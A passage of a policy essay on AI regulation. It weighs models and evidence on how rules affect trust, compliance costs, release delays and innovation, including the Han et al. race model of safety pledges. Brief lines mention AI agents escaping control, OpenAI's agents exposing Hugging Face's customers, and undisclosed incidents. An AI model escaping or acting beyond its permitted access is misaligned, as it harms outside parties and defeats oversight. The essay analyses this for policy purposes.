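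*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how trust and regulation affect each other. In the model, many users, developers and regulators tend to copy whoever in their own group is doing best. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, doesn't assume anyone is perfectly rational.

Everyone has two choices. A user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does neither. A developer either pays extra to make the system safe or doesn't. A regulator either pays to enforce the rules or cuts corners. A safe system gives the user a benefit *b*, and an unsafe one gives *εb*, where *ε* is negative if the system does more harm than good. If a share *y* of developers are safe, a user's average gain from adopting is

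*b* × (*y* + *ε*(1 − *y*))

Suppose a safe system gives the user a benefit of 4 and an unsafe one a loss of 4, so that *ε* is −1. The user then gains on average from adopting only if more than half of developers are safe. If the loss from an unsafe system is 16, more than 80% of developers must be safe.

Developers choose safety when the penalty they expect is larger than the cost of being safe. In the paper's main example, the penalty is 1.5 and the cost is 0.5, so if every user adopts, developers choose safety only when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules.

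Regulators in the basic model receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so they do better by not enforcing them. Developers then stop spending on safety. Users refuse AI if unsafe systems harm them, but keep adopting it if even an unsafe system benefits them. In the second case, all users trust AI even though no developer builds safe systems and no regulator enforces the rules. High trust alone is therefore not evidence that the rules work.

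One possible solution is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but there are few to catch when most developers behave well. In one of the paper's examples, enforcement costs 0.5 and each catch brings a net reward of 1.5, so enforcing is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators enforce less when developers improve, developers then get worse, and the cycle repeats. In some of the simulations, users keep trusting throughout.

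The other solution is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when that record is good. A regulator that fails to enforce the rules then loses the funding that comes with adoption. If the funding is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator does better to keep enforcing even when every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator does better to stop, and this solution fails too.

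In the model, users' trust is warranted when they can tell good regulators from bad ones and will stop trusting the bad ones. The committee and Virkkunen want rules to produce trust, but in the model the rules keep working partly because users are ready to withdraw it. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which presents a later model, defines trust as checking a system less often. It also finds that easy monitoring matters, because without it companies can shift more and more of the risk onto their users.

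Most real users can't name a single AI rule, let alone judge the regulator. Published results would help. Journalists could compare the summaries of Illinois's annual audits, but they can't do this with the White House's benchmark because it is classified. Regulators also need the resources to enforce the rules, which is a serious problem for the EU's thinly staffed AI Office.

Alalawi and colleagues point out that the model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies or let users choose between products. It also ties regulators' income to adoption, which fits an audit firm better than a public authority. For frontier models, I think the biggest omission is people who aren't users. Hugging Face's customers were exposed to OpenAI's agents without having decided to trust them, and a victim of a biological weapon might never have used a chatbot. Cautious users can't protect these people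 by withdrawing their trust, so a regulator has to enforce the rules whatever users think.

### When a rule should lower trust

A rule can raise trust without making anything safer. South Korea's new safety duty, for example, may have reassured people even though it applied to no existing model. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) warns of a related risk, that bad actors could use research on trust to describe their products in ways that win undeserved trust.

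Seals and labels can also reduce trust. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 participants, found that people who were sceptical of a website's seal became more mistrustful of the provider and felt less protected. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that users' trust was fragile when the labels were wrong. If a government certified a model and the model's agents escaped shortly afterwards, the public could lose confidence in every later certificate.

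Good enforcement can also lower trust, because it exposes failures. If California's allegations about undisclosed incidents are right, people who read its complaint have good reason to trust OpenAI less than they did before, when they trusted it partly because they didn't know about the incidents.

The committee wants both more public trust and compulsory incident reporting, but reporting may lower trust for a while, particularly if the reports become public. That would be a reasonable trade, but a minister who judged an AI law by average trust in opinion polls might think the law had failed and be tempted to conceal the next incident. A better measure would be whether people trust careful developers more than careless ones, which they can do only if failures are public.

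## Whether clear rules speed or slow AI development

Critics of binding AI rules often say that rules slow AI down. This could mean slower research into more capable models, later public release, or slower adoption by people and organisations. A rule can slow one of these without slowing the others. If a developer has to give outside testers 20 working days with a finished model, the release may come four weeks later, but the company's researchers can start on the next model in the meantime. Rules might also speed adoption by raising trust, though the evidence for that is weak.

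A rule's clarity and its strictness can each affect the pace of AI development, and their effects are hard to measure separately. New laws often bring unfamiliar wording and heavier duties together, so a later fall in new products could come from either. Guidance can reduce confusion, but it does little to lower the cost of a duty that is expensive even when everyone understands it.

### Guidelines for medical devices

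Some of the best evidence on the effect of clear rules comes from American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new high-risk device before anyone can sell it, and it sometimes publishes guidelines on a type of device after companies have begun applying. Researchers can therefore compare approval times before and after publication.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring out a new type of device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the next company. By a rough calculation, the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of the research, attributes it to the FDA being unsure how to judge different kinds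 of studies and companies being unsure what data to collect. After the FDA published guidelines for nine devices, later applicants were approved about 40% (6.1 months) faster.

Nine devices is a small sample, and the FDA chose when to publish the guidelines. It may have written them after learning how to assess a device, in which case experience explains part of the improvement. Still, six months is a large effect for a document that doesn't change the law.

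The result applies only partly to frontier AI. Developers in the EU, California and South Korea don't need approval before releasing a model, so guidance there would save them legal work and repeated tests rather than months of waiting. Guidance would matter more under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, or under the White House's unpublished framework. Stern's finding on small companies may apply more directly. The share of companies short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers, which suggests that vague rules favour companies with enough money to wait.

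The strictness of rules also matters in the medical device industry. *Regulating the Innovators* finds that after the FDA moved some types of device into a lower risk class with lighter rules, companies filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The largest gains came from smaller companies with little experience of regulation. So a regulator that clarified its rules without loosening them would miss some innovation.

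The lighter rule isn't necessarily better, because testing also helps buyers learn which products work. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* tries to weigh this benefit against the delay testing causes by comparing American medical device rules with the EU's looser ones. In its model, the American level of testing was close to the best, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

Some delay has nothing to do with either property. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an industry survey in which companies waited a median of 19–22 months for a certificate under the EU's current device law. A substantial part of that time goes on preliminary checks and issuing the certificate rather than on technical assessment. The figures may be too high, because companies chose whether to answer the survey. Still, an AI regulator with 40 staff could easily produce the same kind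 of queue.

### Waiting to see what the law will be

Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Policy uncertainty is about whether a law will pass and what it will require. Compliance uncertainty is about whether a product meets a law that already exists, or how long approval will take. Guidelines help with compliance uncertainty but don't help a company predict how Congress will vote.

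Policy uncertainty can hold back investment even when a project looks profitable. Suppose a start-up can spend $10 million on software that ranks job applicants. It will earn $16 million if the coming law is lenient and $6 million if it is strict, and each is equally likely. Investing today brings an average profit of $1 million. If the start-up waits until the law is settled, it can invest only in the lenient case, for an average profit of $3 million. Waiting is therefore more profitable, unless the delay would lose the start-up more than $2 million in sales.

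A clear law helps a company decide sooner whether to invest, but the decision depends partly on how strict the law is. If the legislature announces the strict version, the start-up drops the project at once.

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a research review for Brookings, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) conclude that the evidence that uncertainty holds back innovation is much stronger than the evidence that regulation does, which is mixed. This seems right as a summary, though some of the studies they rely on are far from AI, such as one on uncertainty over monetary policy. Stewart, however, calls the effect of policy uncertainty on innovation mixed, because companies that expect a strict law sometimes start inventing ways to meet it before it passes.

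Uncertainty remains even where there is no law. In *Stuck in translation*, people who work in digital health named both the lack of relevant rules and the complexity of existing ones as major obstacles.

Frontier developers probably react less to uncertainty than the start-up does, because they lose more by waiting. A laboratory that postponed its next model until Congress had voted on three bills would fall behind competitors that didn't. Uncertainty is more likely to discourage the smaller companies that build on frontier models, including those that prepared for the EU's high-risk duties before the Digital Omnibus moved the dates.

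### French labour law and European privacy law

To measure strictness, economists look for a rule that suddenly becomes more demanding at a known threshold. In France, for example, a company with 50 employees must create a works council, set up a health and safety committee and take on several other duties that don't apply to a company with 49.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which extra regulatory duties begin. When foreign demand for their products grew, companies usually innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would bring those duties. The paper estimates that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from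 1.7% to 1.6%.

The lost patents were all for incremental improvements. Companies with a radical idea went ahead anyway, because the gains from a big success outweigh the burden of regulation. But Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of multinational companies that found the opposite. In that study, stronger job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation, so regulation may still slow frontier research.

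AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer that has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has some reason to stop before reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶. A French company can stay at 49 employees for decades and do well, but a frontier laboratory that stayed below a compute threshold would soon fall behind the frontier. Bunching is therefore more likely among companies well behind the leaders.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to AI in subject. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2%. Some of the lost apps would have attracted users, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell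 nearly as much as the total. The paper estimates that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

This study's design is weaker than the French one. The law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so there are few unaffected apps to compare with. Other changes in Google's store in 2018 could account for part of the drop. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained.

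The study's results also reflect uncertainty about the law, not just its strictness. In a survey of 650 German developers, 48% complained of additional costs and 36% said they lacked knowledge of the law's details. One developer had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was uncertain. If many others did the same, better guidance would have kept some apps available without weakening privacy.

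The evidence on investment is similarly mixed. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of 97,717 deals. After the GDPR took effect, American investors led 21% fewer deals in the EU each month, relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. European investors showed no significant decline. The American decline eased over time, and American investors began to invest alongside European partners who knew the local rules. The burden seems to have shrunk as investors learned the rules, which suggests that it came at least partly from a lack of clarity.

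The GDPR's effects are more likely to recur under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems than under the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The GDPR covered all app developers, most of which are tiny, and the AI Act's rules will also reach small companies that make recruitment software. The main duties in the three state laws begin at $500 million in revenue.

### Compliance costs and delayed products

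Most estimates of what AI laws cost are forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates for the AI Act, one of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, when the act was still a proposal and had no chapter on general-purpose models.

AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". In its test, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were asked to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that two American rules would require, and their estimates were much higher than the official figures. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the same method with four models and estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2–6 million over ten years. The chatbots'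 estimates may be no more accurate than the official ones, and none of these figures measures what a frontier developer actually spends on compliance.

For a large developer, paperwork probably costs less than delay. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month. Delaying it by four weeks would postpone more than $90 million in sales, at least fifteen times Rinehart's highest estimate for a decade. The company would never recover some of those sales, because newer models would replace this one within months. Developers can reduce the loss by testing during training, but only if they know beforehand which tests the regulator will accept.

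Companies have delayed products in Europe, but the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed releases indicate that EU law had at most a modest effect. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) mentions that Meta and Apple blamed European rules for their decisions to hold back AI models and features in 2024. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, so they can't have been the direct cause. Apple cited uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both companies were complaining that the rules were unclear, although a company that wants a weaker rule has good reason to say so.

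A developer's own tests can also delay a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. No regulator is known to have ordered the delay, though the EU code also commits OpenAI to hold back a model whose risks the company finds unacceptable.

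GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public waited only a little longer for a new model, and research continued in the meantime. The episode is a good example of a strict standard that delays release but has little effect on the pace of progress in capabilities.

### AI patents after the AI Act

Tomić and Dragičević use 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to test whether three sets of EU rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act, reduced invention. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's applications for core AI patents were 98% above their 2016–20 average, compared with 79% for the United States and 102% for the rest of the world. None of the three sets of rules led to an absolute fall in European patents.

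This comparison shows very little about the AI Act. Companies had no duties under the Act in 2021, so the comparison can only detect a reaction to its announcement. AI patents were also growing quickly everywhere, so any single year would exceed the average of the previous five. The researchers also compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had matched it closely before 2021. The EU came out slightly ahead, but the same test often produced gaps as large for places that hadn't proposed an AI Act. The researchers acknowledge that one year of data is too little for a strong claim.

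More broadly, they find that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, public research funding and the mix of industries explain far more. This is evidence against the claim that regulation is Europe's main problem. However, they measure regulation with a general index of product-market rules, which can't isolate the effect of a law on AI or privacy.

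European patents in privacy technology grew by 23% after the GDPR, compared with 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which the researchers treat as higher quality, growth was 71% in Europe and 44% in the United States. The rules may have discouraged trivial patents and encouraged good ones, though international teams are an imperfect sign of quality. Patent counts also exclude any start-ups that never opened.

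### A model of over-regulation

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine when punishing risky developers does more harm than good. Two developers race to complete *W* steps and win a prize *B*. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes *s* > 1 steps. They also share a small market income *b* each round, in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *r*, the risk of disaster.

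The paper's main example uses *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If both developers are safe, they finish together and split the prize, so each earns on average per round

*B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* = 50 + 2 − 1 = 51

If both are unsafe, each earns

(1 − *r*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) = (1 − *r*)(75 + 2)

When only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize unless a disaster occurs. The table gives the average earnings per round at three levels of risk.

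| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At 20%, the developers do better if both take the risk. At 60%, both would prefer a safe race, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does, so they end up with 30.8 instead of 51. At 90%, a developer facing a safe rival has no reason to be unsafe, and safe development usually prevails.

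The boundaries between these cases depend mostly on speed. If we ignore the small market income, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose to be unsafe if *r* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. A regulator needs to step in only when *r* is between 33% and 78%.

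A regulator could punish every unsafe developer by cutting its speed from 1.5 to 1. At 60% risk this works well, because an unsafe developer then expects 0.4 × 52 = 20.8 and is better off being safe. But at 20% risk it expects 0.8 × 52 = 41.6, so both developers again choose safety and earn 51 instead of 61.6. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but it may not know the risk of a new technology until people are already using it.

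### Why punishing only broken pledges does better

Under the paper's alternative, each developer can pledge before the race to act safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and the regulator punishes only those that pledge and then cheat. Most importantly, a developer willing to pledge will race unsafely if its rival refuses.

At 20% risk, developers refuse the pledge, race unsafely without punishment and earn 61.6. At 60% risk, two honest pledgers earn 51 each, minus any small loss from pledging. A developer that refuses to pledge earns 30.8, because its rival no longer lets it win by playing safe. One that pledges and then cheats earns 20.8. Pledging honestly is therefore the best choice, and the regulator never had to estimate the risk. Rivals can also punish cheats themselves, but some cheats survive if punishing them slows the rivals just as much.

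The result gives some theoretical support to laws that hold companies to their own promises, but much less to the Seoul commitments, which have no sanctions. Real laws also differ from the model. A California developer must publish a framework, though it can promise little in it, and a company that declines to sign the EU code must still comply with the AI Act.

The model's conclusions depend heavily on its use of average payoffs per round, which makes speed valuable in itself. Over a whole race at 20% risk, two safe developers earn 5,100 each in 100 rounds, while two unsafe ones expect about 4,107 each in 67 rounds. The unsafe race scores higher per round only because it ends a third sooner. Averaging per round makes sense if the developers can start another race straight away. If there is only one prize and it will still be there later, the safe race is better even at 20% risk.

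The race model also counts only the developers' earnings, while a disaster with a frontier AI model could hurt people who had no part in the race. When the chance of disaster is 20%, taking risks gains the two developers about 1,410 in total over 67 rounds, by the race model's per-round measure. If that 20% chance applies once to the whole race, harm to outsiders worth more than about 7,100 would outweigh the gain, and that is less than the value of the prize. A pathogen made by a novice with an AI model's help could do far more damage. Blanket punishment, which counts as over-regulation in the race model, would then be the right policy.

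Other assumptions favor pledges. The regulator catches every developer that cheats and slows it by a third, a much harsher penalty than California's maximum of $1 million. Developers learn by copying whoever does well, which works for ordinary products but not for a one-time disaster. Han and colleagues note that when more developers join the race, the zone in which safety wins by itself disappears. With half a dozen frontier companies, one company's refusal could release the others from their pledges, much as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

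### Is slowing AI a cost or the aim?

All of this research treats less innovation as a loss unless something else offsets it. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a Cato Institute paper, examines what Americans may give up when states pass AI laws. A delayed model could have helped someone find a drug or a hospital patch its software, and those people rarely know what they missed. If only careful countries slow down, the least careful developers may also take the lead.

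Others want AI development to slow down, as Anthropic's original promise to pause and the SAFE AI Act draft both show. They argue mainly that tests and safeguards need time to catch up with new models. If so, slowing research is the purpose of the rule, and a study that recorded the slowdown as lost innovation would treat the law's intended effect as a harm.

The start-up waited for the law because it couldn't get its $10 million back once it was spent, and because it would soon know more. A government has the same reason to delay a release of open weights, which nobody can recall. It has much less reason to delay a chatbot that the developer can switch off within the hour. Delay is also useful only if someone learns from it, so a six-month delay that ended with no new tests would not be worthwhile.

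The two sides are often talking about the speed of different things. People who fear losing control of AI are mostly worried about capability research, while people concerned about missed benefits are mostly thinking of release and adoption. A government could in principle restrict the most dangerous research while making it quicker to sell a tested model. Debating that option would be more useful than debating whether regulation is good for innovation, but it wouldn't end the disagreement, because some of the benefits, such as new medicines, may depend on more capable models.

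Most existing rules are badly suited to slowing research because they apply mainly around release. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to build the next one. A long delay before release could even widen the gap between the models that outsiders can study and those that companies use themselves. Slowing research would require rules on training and internal use, and the other leading countries would need to adopt them too.

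Vague rules work poorly both for people who want faster AI development and for people who want it slower. They slow small or cautious companies but do little to restrain a rich one that is willing to risk going to court. Someone who wants AI development to slow down should prefer a limit that every developer can understand and none can argue its way around, even though companies would also know exactly how close to it they can go.
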